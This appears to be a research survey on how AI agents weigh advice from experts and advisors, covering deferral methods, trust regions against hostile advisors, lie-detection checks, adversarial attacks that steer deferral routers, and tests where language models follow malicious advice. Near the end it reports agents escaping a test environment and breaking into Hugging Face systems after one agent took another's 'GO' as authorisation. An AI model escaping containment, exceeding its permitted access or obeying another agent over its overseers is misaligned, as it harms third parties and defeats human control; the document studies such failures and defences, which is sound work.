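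The method still helped in one test where the advisor did not match its assumptions. Asmar and Kochenderfer replaced the advisor with a crude sensor. It did not mislead the agent, but it could only recommend going north, west or east, and only when the opponent was near the matching wall and the agent wasn't. The forgetting agent scored −7.4 with about three questions per trial, far better than the −10.8 without advice.

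### Deferring to an expert who drifts

A system that learns to defer doesn't weigh the expert's answer but follows a rule r(x), which equals 1 if case x goes to the expert and 0 if the classifier decides. Its loss is

(1 − r(x)) × [classifier is wrong] + r(x) × [expert is wrong],

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it isn't. The average loss is lowest if the system defers whenever the expert's chance of being right is at least as high as the classifier's. For the man with chest pain, this is the same 70% threshold as before.

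The usual training method treats "defer" as one more possible answer. The system learns to give a high score to the true answer, and also to "defer" whenever the expert was right. With enough data and a clinician who is right 80% of the time, the scores for the man with chest pain settle at 39% for "can wait" (0.7 / 1.8), 17% for "urgent" (0.3 / 1.8) and 44% for "defer" (0.8 / 1.8), so the system defers. If the clinician were right 60% of the time, "can wait" would score 44% and "defer" 38%, so the system would answer "can wait" itself.

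Most systems that learn when to defer to an expert assume her accuracy is fixed, because their training data record her answer to each case but not when she gave it. The score for "defer" therefore reflects her average accuracy. This does no harm if she is always better than the classifier or always worse, but it matters if she is better at some times of day and worse at others, because the better choice for the same kind of patient then depends on the time.

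Mou and colleagues built two systems that allow for changes in an expert's quality. One has a separate "defer" score for each position in a work session, such as the 30th image. The other uses a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from case to case and also takes the expert's most recent verified result as input. During use, the system has such results only for cases it deferred to the expert.

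They tested both on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of three real annotators. Annotator 454's accuracy was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then collapsed. Annotator 1004's accuracy fell briefly to about 15% and then recovered. Annotator 54's accuracy changed more gradually. The table shows the percentage of images that the system as a whole got right.

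| | Annotator 454 | Annotator 1004 | Annotator 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes a fixed expert | 90.4 | 91.5 | 93.9 |
| Separate score for each position | 93.8 | 93.5 | 94.9 |
| Recurrent network | 93.7 | 93.7 | 94.8 |
| Recurrent network without recent results | 93.3 | 93.6 | 94.8 |

Almost all of the gain came from learning the expert's usual pattern in advance. Recent results added at most 0.36 points. They helped more when the expert broke the pattern, adding 0.2 to 0.6 points during an unexpected 15-point drop. Late results did more damage than wrong ones. For annotator 454, delivering results only every ten images cut their contribution from 0.36 to 0.15 points, while flipping 30% of them cut it only to 0.27. This is because old results reflect how the expert used to perform, while occasional false results average out.

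These were also extreme cases. Of 2,571 annotators, 18 had lost more than ten points of accuracy during the session, and Mou and colleagues chose the three from that group. For their test on chest X-rays, they took the pattern of a radiologist's working week from a fatigue study and scaled it to the accuracy of real radiologists. The resulting drift was too small to change who should read which image, so they amplified it until accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%. The chance that the system scored a patient with a given finding above one without it then rose from 79% to 84%. A hospital whose radiologists drift as little as the original pattern suggests would gain little from tracking the drift.

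Relying on a learned pattern can also make a system less accurate. When sessions ran ten images longer than in training and annotator 54 was ten points less accurate than expected, the recurrent network did 1.6 points worse than the system that assumed a fixed expert. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) depends even more on the pattern. It assumes every expert warms up and then tires along a curve of a set shape, and varies only the curve's details during training. That should help if experts tire this way, but the Swedish triage nurses showed no sign of the shortcuts expected from decision fatigue.

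### Correcting an answer instead of accepting it

Deferral, which means using an expert's answer unchanged, wastes an expert whose mistakes are predictable. Suppose an agent's own temperature forecasts are off by 2 degrees, and a weather service always forecasts exactly 3 degrees too high. By squared error, the usual measure, the service scores 9 and the agent 4, so an agent that can only defer should never ask the service. If the agent can subtract 3 degrees from the service's forecast, it gets the exact temperature.

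*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent learn such corrections. Before it asks an expert, the agent chooses a formula that turns its disagreement with the expert into an adjustment, and it applies that formula to whatever answer arrives. The formula can shift the answer, stretch or shrink the disagreement, and treat large disagreements differently from small ones. For an expert it has never consulted, the agent starts with a correction based on all the others, then shifts towards one specific to that expert if that predicts better.

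The agent has to judge whether an expert's answers are worth buying before it has learned to correct them well. A useful expert can look useless at this stage because the agent is adjusting her answers badly. If it stops buying them, it also stops improving the correction. The algorithm adds a bonus to experts whose corrected answers could still turn out to be good, and gives less weight to results from when it was most uncertain. Under the paper's assumptions, the algorithm's total regret over T rounds grows in proportion to √T log T, which is slower than T.

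The researchers compared it with seven methods that use answers unchanged, on one artificial data stream and three based on weather records. Its squared error plus fees was 7% lower than the best alternative's on data from the German city of Jena, and 2% to 3% lower on the other three streams. As the researchers raised the fee fiftyfold on the Jena data, it went from buying answers in 96% of rounds to 0.1%, and its advantage nearly vanished.

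Most of the benefit seems to come from the correction rather than from careful buying. A simpler buying rule with the same corrections matched the full algorithm on three of the four streams. At the standard fees, the algorithm bought an answer in every scored round for Jena and Delhi, so it hardly had to choose. The experts were statistical models and simulated sensors, which probably have steadier biases than people. The agent also learned the correct answer after every round, whether or not it had asked an expert, which is realistic for temperature forecasts but often not for diagnoses.

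An agent can also improve an expert's answer by giving her extra information first. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026), the system chooses both the expert and the information to buy for her, such as a relevant document. The best choice may be an expert who does badly without the document but very well with it, so a single reliability figure for her would be misleading.

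### An agent that stops asking stops learning

An agent can check an advisor's answers only when it asks for them, so it usually corrects too much trust but may never correct too little. Suppose the triage program pages each new clinician five times and then stops paging her unless at least four of her answers prove right. It will keep 34% of the clinicians who are right only 60% of the time, but because it continues to page them, later outcomes will show how often they are wrong. It will also drop 8% of the clinicians who are right 90% of the time, and it will get no more answers from them that could correct the mistake.

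Asmar and Kochenderfer's learning agents had this problem in a version of RockSample that deducted one point for each question. They never asked any, so they scored 10.2 whatever the advisor's quality and couldn't discover what that quality was. Their caution was reasonable, because an agent that assumed its advisor was good scored 11.5 with a good advisor but 3.2 with a random one. Forgetting didn't help, because it only makes an agent uncertain again, and an uncertain agent asks only if consulting an advisor of unknown quality is worth the lost point.

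One remedy is to ask at random from time to time. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026), the agent sees only whether the option it chose was right, whether that was its own answer or an expert's. With a small probability, it picks an available option at random instead of the one it prefers. This probability falls from 10% at the thousandth decision to 1% at the millionth. Regret grows in proportion to T^(2/3), where T is the number of decisions.

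The shrinking rate is efficient if the agent can predict an expert's changes from information it already has, such as the time of day, which is how the theory handles drift. But it is poor at detecting unexpected changes. With four possible answers and three experts, an agent at its millionth decision would randomly try a particular expert about once in 700 cases.

An agent can fall into the same trap when judging its own accuracy. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that either gives its own answer or sends the question to a queue of experts. The system learns whether its own answer was right only after an expert has dealt with the question. If early luck makes it too confident about one kind of answer, it stops sending the questions it would answer that way and never discovers its mistakes. The paper's algorithm therefore relies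 on the lowest accuracy that is plausible given the results so far. Over 50,000 questions, it would treat 20 correct answers out of 20 as an accuracy of only 52%, and 100 out of 100 as 88%. The system sends many questions to experts at first and fewer as the evidence grows. It also takes into account how long each question would delay those behind it in the queue.

Saketos and colleagues assume that the experts are always right and that the model's accuracy doesn't change. If the experts were fallible, the system would count their mistakes as the model's errors. On yes-or-no questions, a model that is right 95% of the time would agree with an independent expert who is right 90% of the time in only 86% of cases. If the system treated the expert's answers as the truth, it would put the model's accuracy at 86% and defer to the less accurate expert.

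An agent can also learn about one expert by asking another. *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses an archive of every expert's past forecasts to learn which experts' errors rise and fall together. When the agent later consults one expert, it also updates its beliefs about the rest. If two forecasts have a correlation of 0.8, seeing one removes 64% of the variance in the agent's prediction of the other. On three real datasets, this method had a lower average loss than eight alternatives, without consulting any experts at random. But it needs a good archive, and asking one expert can't reveal a change that affects only another. For example, if a whole radiology department is short of sleep, the agent can learn about all the radiologists from one radiologist's errors, but it can't learn from her colleagues'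 errors that she has recovered after a nap.

To learn how reliable an advisor is now, an agent has to ask her questions, but it doesn't have to follow her answers. For example, a triage program could page a radiologist about a few patients whose outcomes it will learn anyway, act on its own judgement, and compare her answers with the results. This takes some of her time but doesn't expose any patient to her mistakes. The method is slow, though. Starting from even odds, the program needs about 13 verified answers to become 95% sure that she is now right 90% of the time and not 60%. If it checks one patient in a hundred, that takes about 1,300 patients, and her shift will probably end before then.

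## How can misleading answers be detected and their damage limited?

Comparing a radiologist's answers with known outcomes shows how reliable she is only if she treats the checked cases like all the others. A hostile radiologist can answer honestly for months and then lie about the one patient who matters to her, and an agent that tracks her accuracy will trust her most at that moment. If she is the agent's only advisor, the agent can limit how far any one report changes its decision and ask questions in ways that make lies easier to catch.

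### A limit on what one report can change

In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) work out the best way for an agent to use one advisor who may be hostile. The advisor reports its true belief with a known probability, α. Otherwise it can report anything, and the agent, which also has its own evidence, prepares for the reports that would hurt it most. Dworczak and Smolin assume the worst because the agent can't rule out any particular pattern of bad answers. They don't claim that a faulty advisor is malicious.

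They prove that every optimal rule is equivalent to using a *trust region*, a set of reports that the agent takes at face value. The agent replaces any report outside the region with one on the region's edge, choosing the one whose optimal action would do best if the original report were true. It then combines this milder report with its own evidence by Bayes' rule. If the world has only two possible states, such as sick and healthy, the region is a range of probabilities, and the agent moves a report outside that range to the nearer end.

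In a medical example, a doctor decides whether to send a patient for further tests, with help from an AI that reads X-rays. In the simplest version, half of the patients are sick and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. The doctor and the AI have independent evidence, and each is equally likely to arrive at any probability of sickness from 0% to 100%. If the AI is truthful 75% of the time, the trust region runs from 36% to 64%.

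With the trust region, the AI's report can never settle the decision alone. Suppose the AI reports a 95% chance of sickness. A doctor who fully trusted this report would order tests unless her own evidence put the chance below 5%. With the trust region, she treats the report as 64% and orders tests only if her own evidence puts the chance at 36% or more.

The table shows how often the doctor decides correctly if the AI misleads her as badly as it can whenever it isn't truthful. Without the AI, she is right 75% of the time.

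| Chance that the AI is truthful | Trust region | Accuracy if she believes every report | Accuracy with the trust region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% only | 54.2% | 75.0% |
| 60% | 45% to 55% | 60.0% | 75.3% |
| 75% | 36% to 64% | 68.8% | 76.7% |
| 90% | 24% to 76% | 77.5% | 79.7% |
| 100% | 0% to 100% | 83.3% | 83.3% |

The trust region improves little on working alone until the AI is nearly always truthful. It is more valuable as protection, because when the AI is truthful less than 86% of the time, a doctor who believes every report does worse than she would alone.

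The range of reports the doctor can believe shifts if one mistake is worse than the other. When missing a sick patient does more harm, she already leans towards testing, so a high report changes her decisions less and a liar gains less by sending one. She can believe higher reports than before, but should be more sceptical of low ones.

### Why the edge is at 36%

The position of the edge follows from how a hostile AI would lie. It does the most damage by sending low reports about the half of patients it considers more likely to be sick than healthy, of whom 75% are sick on average. A truthful AI reports below 36% for 36% of patients, of whom 18% are sick on average.

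If the AI is truthful 75% of the time, truthful low reports cover 27% of all patients (0.75 × 0.36) and hostile ones cover 12.5% (0.25 × 0.5). The chance that a patient with a low report is sick is therefore

(0.27 × 0.18 + 0.125 × 0.75) / (0.27 + 0.125) ≈ 36%.

A doctor is right to treat every low report as a 36% chance that the patient is sick. If she instead took reports at face value down to 24%, patients with reports below that level would have about a 38% chance of being sick, and she would send too many of them home.

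This balance is the core of the paper's minimax argument, which treats the problem as a game in which the hostile AI wins whatever the doctor loses. If the doctor announces her rule before the AI picks its lies, her best rule guarantees a certain accuracy. She should do at least as well if the AI announces its lies first, since she can then choose the best rule against them. Dworczak and Smolin prove that she does no better, as long as the numbers of possible signals are finite, and they find the same balance in the medical example. With 75% truthfulness, the trust region guarantees 76.7% accuracy however the AI lies, and the AI has a way of lying that prevents any rule from doing better. To achieve this, it must spread its lies so that every low report, not just the average one, implies a 36% chance of sickness.

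The doctor can therefore publish her rule without giving a hostile advisor any further advantage. But in this model she should never show the advisor her own evidence, because a liar could use it to choose better lies. Withholding evidence is harder in practice because an honest advisor often needs the context. Anthropic's advisor tool, for example, sends the larger model the full transcript.

### How honest does an advisor have to be?

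Suppose a question has two equally likely answers, and an advisor that knows the right one is truthful only 30% of the time. If it lied in the other 70% of cases, the agent could simply reverse its answers. But if it also gives the right answer in two sevenths of those cases, exactly half of all its answers are right (0.3 + 0.7 × 2/7 = 0.5), and the agent learns nothing from them. A liar can do this whenever the chance of a truthful report is one half or less, so with two possible answers such an advisor is worthless. Above one half, the advisor is right more often than wrong even if it lies in all the remaining cases.

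A liar has more difficulty making its reports worthless when there are more possible answers. Suppose ten diagnoses are equally likely and the advisor is truthful 15% of the time. Its reports would be worthless only if it named the right diagnosis exactly 10% of the time, but its truthful reports alone make it right 15% of the time. The best it can do is spread its lies evenly over the nine wrong diagnoses. The diagnosis it names then has a 15% chance of being right, while each of the others has about 9.4%. Dworczak and Smolin prove that with N possible states, the chance of truthfulness needed to keep reports from being worthless lies between 1/N and one half. The exact value depends on how varied the advisor's information is.

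An agent can use such faint information only if its options are finely graded. If it has just two actions and no evidence of its own, it should usually trust either every report or none, and the honesty rate above which it should trust them is never below one half. Let G be the average gain per patient from rushing those whom an honest clinician would call urgent, and L the average loss from rushing the others. The threshold is the larger of G and L, divided by G + L. The man with chest pain has a 30% chance of an emergency, so if the clinician always knows the truth, G is 0.3 and L is 0.7. She must then be honest more than 70% of the time, the same figure that the simpler calculation gave for her accuracy. If she is right only 90% of the time when honest, G is 0.2 and L is 0.6, and the threshold rises to 75%.

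All these rules need a value for α, which the agent isn't given. Overestimating α is worse than underestimating it. If the doctor assumes 90% truthfulness when the real figure is 60%, her accuracy can fall to 71.5%, lower than she would achieve alone. If she assumes 60% when the real figure is 90%, she is still right at least 76.8% of the time. She gives up about three percentage points of possible accuracy but can't do worse than she would without the AI.

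The model also assumes that an advisor is equally likely to be truthful about every patient. An advisor who lies about one patient in a hundred has an α of 99% overall, which would justify believing reports from 8% to 92%. But if those lies cover everyone in one recognisable group, α for that group is zero, and the system will still believe any lie about them that falls within this wide trust region.

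### Why a good record is weak evidence

The obvious way to estimate α is from the advisor's past answers. Suppose a program starts by treating every level of reliability from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then checks 50 answers and finds them all correct. The standard formula for the chance that the next answer is correct, (correct answers + 1) / (all answers + 2), gives 51/52, or about 98%.

The formula assumes that the advisor treats the next question like the previous 50. An advisor who plans to lie only when the stakes are high would have the same record if those 50 questions were all low-stakes. If the program starts with a 10% suspicion that an otherwise faultless advisor has such a plan, it should be just as suspicious after 50 correct answers, or 5,000, if none of the questions had high stakes.

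A perfect record can be a bad sign. If honest clinicians are right 95% of the time, only about 8% of them would answer 50 routine questions without a mistake. If a strategist never slips on routine cases, 50 correct answers should raise the probability that a clinician is a strategist from 10% to 59%. A careful strategist would presumably make a few harmless mistakes to avoid detection.

In economics, Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models a person who must decide whether to trust an advisor whose motives are uncertain. The advisor becomes credible by being consistently accurate and useful, and in some situations can then gain by exploiting that credibility. Bénabou and Laroque (1992) extended the model to advisors whose own information is imperfect. In both models, according to Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001), an advisor whose interests are opposed to the decision maker's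 sometimes tells the truth to build a reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it.

In a related model, the advisor is most dishonest when its reputation is best. Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti (2022), in *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty*, give the example of a health agency that warns the public about an infectious disease. The public wants to take precautions only when the risk is high, but the agency always wants it to. The agency may follow a fixed and mostly honest policy, or it may be strategic, and its reputation is how likely the public thinks it is to be the first type. In the equilibrium that is best for a strategic agency, it issues a warning every time when its reputation is very high, and the public still complies.

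It is reasonable for the public to follow the warnings. Suppose the risk is high in 40% of periods, the mostly honest type of agency gives a false warning in 20% of the other periods, and the public is 95% sure that it is dealing with that type. Even if a strategic agency always warns, a warning is right about 74% of the time. The public learns the true risk after every period, but a false warning doesn't expose a strategic agency, because the mostly honest type gives some too.

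### Making betrayal unprofitable

If an advisor is self-interested rather than bent on harm, the agent can try to make lying unprofitable. *The Economics of Trust and Reputation* (Cabral, 2005) describes a seller who keeps up quality as long as the future profit from being trusted exceeds the gain from cheating once. Suppose an advisor earns $10 for each honest answer and values each payment at 95% of the one before. A lifetime of honest answers is then worth 10 / (1 − 0.95), or $200. If a discovered lie ends the relationship, the advisor will be honest while a lie would bring in less than $200. But it would still gain by telling a $1,000 lie, even if it had resisted many $5 temptations.

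In Cabral's model of lending, a borrower can repay each loan or run off with the money. The lender can discourage default by lending less in the periods when it is most tempting. Making every loan smaller by the same proportion doesn't help, because it reduces the future profit from honesty as much as the gain from running off. An AI agent could likewise rely on an advisor for routine decisions and limit what it decides on her answer alone in the few cases where she would gain unusually much by lying.

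Reputation is no protection if an advisor can return under a new name. As Cabral explains, a seller could then cheat and start again. Newcomers therefore have to give something up before anyone trusts them, such as an entry fee or better pay during a trial period, and the loss must exceed what they could gain by cheating and starting over. An online service that lets anyone register as an expert for free lacks this protection.

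Close scrutiny of an advisor's record can also make honest advisors less truthful. In Morris's model, the decision maker thinks the advisor may always favour one answer. Suppose a hospital suspects some clinicians of answering "can wait" to keep beds free. An honest clinician who says "can wait" loses some of her reputation even if she turns out to be right, because a biased clinician says it more often. So that the hospital will listen to her in future, she may call a patient urgent when she thinks he can wait. If reputation matters enough to her, her answers carry no information. In this model, monitoring also restrains biased advisors and helps to identify them, and whether these benefits outweigh the loss depends on the details.

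### Catching a lie

The agent can also look for direct evidence that an answer is false. Each of the usual checks misses a different kind of lie.

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Planted questions with known answers | Frequent lies and careless work | Lies saved for cases that no planted question resembles |
| The same question in other words | Guesses and improvised lies | A simple false story, or a sincere error that the advisor repeats |
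| An independent source | Lies about anything the other source knows | Lies that both sources tell, and facts that only the advisor has |
| Judging the advised action without the argument for it | Bad actions with persuasive arguments | Bad actions that the agent can't recognise by itself |
| Evidence that the agent can check | False claims that leave a checkable trace | Evidence that is true but selective |

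Anthropic planted a test question by replacing a routine permission request with a dangerous command to see who would refuse it. If an advisor lies in 5% of cases and can't tell which questions are planted, 59 planted questions give a 95% chance of catching at least one lie. If the advisor lies in 1% of cases, the same chance requires 299. A wrong answer may be an honest mistake, so the agent also needs to know how often honest advisors fail the same questions.

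A test works only if the advisor doesn't recognise it. Hiding a test may be easier when the advisor is an AI. In a 2024 model by Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, as Dworczak and Smolin describe it, the decision maker can simulate a task and deny the AI any memory of earlier rounds, so the AI can't tell whether a given task is real. This is much harder with a person, who may remember the last case or notice that a patient's name is invented.

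Planted questions can also deter lies, but deterring a very profitable lie takes many of them. Suppose the earlier advisor, for whom honesty is worth $200, gains nothing from a lie in a planted case and loses the relationship. If a lie in a real case would bring in $250, lying stops being worthwhile once more than a fifth of such cases are planted. If it would bring in $1,000, more than four fifths have to be planted. An agent that sees only a few high-stakes cases a year would then have to invent most of the cases it asks about.

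Repeating a question in different words works best against an advisor who is making up answers on the spot. Honest people fail this check too. Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistent scores in a fifth of the repeated ratings in PRISM, so a contradiction is a reason to look closer but doesn't prove deceit. With an AI advisor, the agent can question separate copies that can't see one another's answers. If each copy picks one of ten plausible falsehoods at random, two copies will give the same one only a tenth of the time. But copies of the same model may well choose the same lie without communicating. Questions about details that follow from the claim are harder to prepare for. For example, the triage program could ask one copy whether the man takes any heart medicine and another what explains his slow pulse.

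Checking an advisor against a second source raises many false alarms if lies are rare. Suppose an advisor lies in 2% of answers to yes-or-no questions and is otherwise right 95% of the time, while an independent source is right 90% of the time. The source will contradict 90% of the lies but also 14% of the honest answers, so only about 12% of the contradictions will involve a lie. The check is still worthwhile if following up a contradiction takes little effort. It fails if the second source copies the advisor or colludes with it, as hostile raters in a crowd can.

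An argument can mislead an agent that would have judged the bare recommendation correctly, so the agent can judge the recommended action before considering the argument for it. Shihab and colleagues tested a filter that works roughly this way. At the pass rates they measured, if 10% of suggestions were corrupted, the filter would discard a third of the good advice, and about 7% of the suggestions the agent accepted would still be corrupted.

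The weakness is hard to avoid, because an agent usually asks about things it can't judge well. Hiding the argument also hides any facts in it. The agent could instead record its own judgement of the action, then read the argument and verify the factual claims that would change its mind.

### Evidence that needs no trust

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, and an agent that can check an answer doesn't need to know whether the advisor is honest. For example, it can test a delivery plan against every deadline, or multiply the proposed factors of a large number to see whether they produce that number.

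A machine-checked proof is the clearest example of an answer that can be checked without trusting its author. The author writes the proof in a formal language, and a small program confirms that each step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. A proof that passes is as good from a hostile AI as from an honest mathematician. The reader still has to trust the checking program and make sure that the theorem means what it seems to mean, because a hostile author could prove a slightly different statement that is true but useless.

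Most evidence gives weaker protection. A program that passes all its tests may still do harm on inputs that nobody tested. A clinician can support the answer "can wait" with a genuine normal heart tracing and leave out the abnormal one from an hour earlier. Checking the tracing supplied would not reveal the omission, so the agent has to ask for everything of a given kind, such as all the tracings since the man arrived, preferably from the hospital's records. For many questions, such as whether a patient seemed frightened, there is no evidence to check.

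An agent that lacks the resources to verify every answer can use the trust region to choose which ones to check. Dworczak and Smolin suggest that an organisation could send an extreme report for additional tests, a second reading or human approval instead of replacing it with a milder one. The X-ray AI's moderate reports would go straight to the doctor, while a report of 95% would trigger another scan. This reserves the checks for the reports with which a liar could do the most damage.

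### Attacks on the choice of advisor

An attacker may be able to mislead an agent that chooses among several advisors by making it ask the wrong one, without corrupting any of them. As Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, a deferral system with several experts compares each expert's chance of being right with its own. It estimates these chances from the case itself, so somebody who can alter the case slightly can change who handles it.

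Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, studied this weakness in systems whose classifier and experts are already trained and only the *router*, which assigns cases, is still learning. The attacker changes the input too slightly for a person to notice. An *untargeted* attack tries to send the case to anyone but the best choice, while a *targeted* attack tries to send it to a particular expert, perhaps a weak one. The attacker may have a financial motive. For example, a specialist paid per case could have a partner steer cases towards her.

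The researchers tested both attacks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. They simulated three experts, each right 94% of the time on the categories assigned to them. The third expert had only a few categories, and the attacker knew this. The table shows the percentage of photographs that the whole system got right.

| | Ordinary router | Defended router |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 72.8 | 67.0 |
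| Untargeted attack | 17.2 | 49.8 |
| Steered to expert 1 | 54.4 | 62.4 |
| Steered to expert 2 | 45.4 | 62.1 |
| Steered to expert 3 (weak) | 13.4 | 64.8 |

The attacks changed only the routing. The classifier and experts answered as they would have for the original photographs, so the whole drop from 72.8% to 13.4% came from asking the wrong party.

The router scores each possible choice and picks the one with the highest score. During training, the defence, called SARD, looks for the small change to each input that would most alter the gaps between these scores, and penalises the router in proportion to the effect. The router therefore learns scores that change little when somebody tampers slightly with the input. Montreuil and colleagues prove that, under certain technical conditions, training with this kind of penalty leads towards the best possible routing under attack.

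When nobody attacked, the defended router was 5.8 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary one. Judged by average accuracy alone, that loss is worth accepting if attackers steer more than about 10% of cases to the weak expert, or make untargeted attacks on more than about 15%. A hospital might accept it even if attacks were much rarer, if they were aimed at patients for whom a mistake would be fatal. The defence reduced performance less on the other tasks. In an object-detection test, an untargeted attack lowered the ordinary system's score from 44.4 to 9.7, but the defended system's only from 43.9 to 39.0. In predicting house prices, the defended system was as accurate as the ordinary one without an attack and barely got worse with one.

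The protection covers only small changes to the input, and the defended router still lost 17 points on the photographs under an untargeted attack. The protection also does not guard against a hostile expert who answers honestly while the router is learning which experts to rely on. She would earn her high score during that period, and the router would keep sending her cases after she began to lie.

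## How well do people and language models resist misleading advice?

Planted questions, trust regions and defended routers protect an agent only if someone has built them in. Most language models and most people lack such defenses and act on their impression of the advice they read.

Robinson and colleagues tested how six language models handle a malicious advisor in three tasks. In web navigation, the agent follows links between real websites, some carrying viruses, to find a safe download of a video game. In online shopping, it picks the best of several listings for the same item while avoiding a scam. In code merging, it chooses among four proposed changes to a program, only one of which fixes a security flaw. GPT-5 plays the advisor, which has access to the best action and sends a message at every step, either to help the agent or to mislead it.

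The table shows the share of tasks solved, averaged over the six models.

| | No advice | Harmful advice | Helpful advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web navigation (4 tasks) | 79% | 29% | 83% |
| Code merging (10 tasks) | 67% | 41% | 98% |
| Online shopping (10 tasks) | 68% | 22% | 92% |
| Average of the three | 71% | 31% | 91% |

Harmful advice lowered models' scores by 40.6 percentage points on average, and helpful advice raised them by 19.9. In online shopping, misled models did about as well as picking a listing at random. Skill at the task gave little protection. Across the 18 combinations of model and environment, the correlation between scores with no advice and scores under harmful advice was only 0.28, which could easily be chance. Claude Opus 4.8 fell only from 70% to 60% in code merging but from 75% to 0% in web navigation, though the web navigation drop represents just three of four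 tasks.

An agent that ignored the advisor would score 71% in both conditions, while one that always obeyed would score close to 0% with harmful advice and close to 100% with helpful advice. The actual averages are consistent with a model that obeyed harmful advice on about 57% of tasks, obeyed helpful advice on about 69%, and otherwise worked alone. This estimate is crude, but it suggests the models hardly distinguished between the two kinds of advisor.

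### Following advice that the model itself rates as harmful

The models could tell good actions from bad ones when asked. Robinson and colleagues had them rate each recommended action from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (the best possible progress). The harmful advisor's actions averaged −0.47 and the helpful advisor's averaged +0.54. All six models rated the helpful advisor's actions higher. The researchers conclude that the models fail through naive trust, because they can evaluate a recommended action but don't do so when they read the advice.

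This explains much of the failure but perhaps not all of it. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Grok 4.5 gave harmful actions the lowest ratings and also lost the least to harmful advice (28 and 37 points), so better judgement may help a little. But DeepSeek V4 Flash, which gave the third-lowest ratings, lost the most (48 points), and six models are too few to be sure.

Something similar happened outside this experiment in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into systems at the company Hugging Face. According to Robinson and colleagues, one agent had reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then wrote "GO" on a message board the agents had improvised, and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and ran the code.

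### A harness that rates each suggestion

Robinson and colleagues built a *vigilance harness*, which keeps the advisor's argument out of the decision. It makes three separate calls to the model. The first extracts the recommended action from the advisor's message. The second rates that action without seeing the message. The third chooses an action as if there were no advisor. The harness then uses a formula to choose between the recommended action and the model's own choice.

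The formula keeps a running trust score, λ, between 0 and 1. A rating v counts as evidence about whether the advisor is helpful, and Bayes' rule gives

P = λ(1 + v) / [λ(1 + v) + (1 − λ)(1 − v)].

The harness doesn't move all the way to P. It takes a partial step, which is larger for stronger ratings:

new λ = λ + α × |v| × (P − λ), with α = 0.5.

If trust starts at 0.5 and the model rates the first suggestion at −0.5, then P = 0.25 and trust falls to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.25 − 0.5) = 0.4375.

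To choose an action, the harness gives λ points to the advisor's recommendation and τ points to the model's own choice, where λ measures trust in the advisor and τ estimates how often the model succeeds alone. If the two choices differ, the harness follows the recommendation only when λ is greater than τ. For a model that succeeds 70% of the time, the harness would reject the suggestion in the example, since 0.4375 is less than 0.7.

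BaRe-Mem learned its advisors' reliability from verified outcomes, but the harness relies entirely on the model's ratings and doesn't require checking whether a suggestion was right. These are the average scores with each defence.

| | Harmful advice | Helpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 30.6% | 91.1% |
| Warning in the instructions | 48.7% | 75.5% |
| Vigilance harness | 66.9% | 73.9% |
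| No advisor at all | 71.2% | 71.2% |

The warning told the model that the recommendation might be helpful or manipulative, and to follow it only if it seemed correct. Under harmful advice, the warning recovered 18.1 points, about half the 36.4 points that the harness recovered. In code merging, the warning recovered less than one point. Both defences also made the models reject good advice, which lost them 15.6 points with the warning and 17.2 with the harness.

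The harness therefore came close to ignoring the advisor. It kept fewer than three of the 20 points that helpful advice had added. Its average score is higher than with both full exposure and no advisor only if about 32% to 39% of the advice is harmful, and even then by less than half a point.

This follows from the formula. If trust starts at 0.5, the first suggestion can move it by at most v²/4, leaving it between 0.25 and 0.75. Shopping and code merging each involve a single decision, so an agent with τ = 0.7 accepts a recommendation that differs from its own choice only if it rates that recommendation at about 0.9 or higher. Ratings of helpful suggestions averaged 0.92 in code merging but only 0.65 in shopping, where the harness kept little of their benefit.

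A lower τ works much better for these single decisions. At τ = 0.5, the agent accepts any suggestion that it rates above zero. With helpful advice, it then solved 100% of the code tasks and 93% of the shopping tasks, at least as many as without the harness. With harmful advice, it solved 55% and 58%, compared with 41% and 22% without the harness. But this setting failed in web navigation, where the agent solved only 33% of tasks with helpful advice. Most of those websites look dangerous, and the models rated even the right links at only 0.05 on average, so the ratings were of little use to the harness. In a separate test with Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the models also rated bad moves less accurately, and the simple warning protected them better than the harness.

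The running trust score creates a weakness in longer tasks. The experiment didn't test for it, because each advisor was either helpful or harmful throughout. If an advisor has earned a trust of 0.9 and then makes a suggestion that the model rates at −0.5, trust falls only to about 0.86. That is still above a τ of 0.7, so the harness takes an action that the model considers harmful. An advisor could exploit this by behaving well at first. A developer could block the attack by rejecting every suggestion with a clearly negative rating, whatever the advisor's record.

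### Confidently false claims from users

The user can also mislead an agent without intending to. *When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) presents AskBench, a benchmark that turns ordinary test questions into conversations. In half of it, the user gives all the facts correctly but adds false claims about how to solve the problem. For example, in a physics question about short-lived particles crossing a detector, the user says that path length doesn't affect how many survive. The model should correct such claims before answering.

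| | Accuracy on the ordinary tests | Accuracy with false claims added | Corrected every false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 84% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82% | 73% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56% | 44% | 19% |

The losses of 9 to 11 points are much smaller than those in the experiments with a harmful advisor. The comparison is loose, since the ordinary tests contained more questions than the 400 in this half of AskBench. The losses may be smaller because the false claims left the facts intact, so the model could solve the problem from the beginning and notice the contradiction. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

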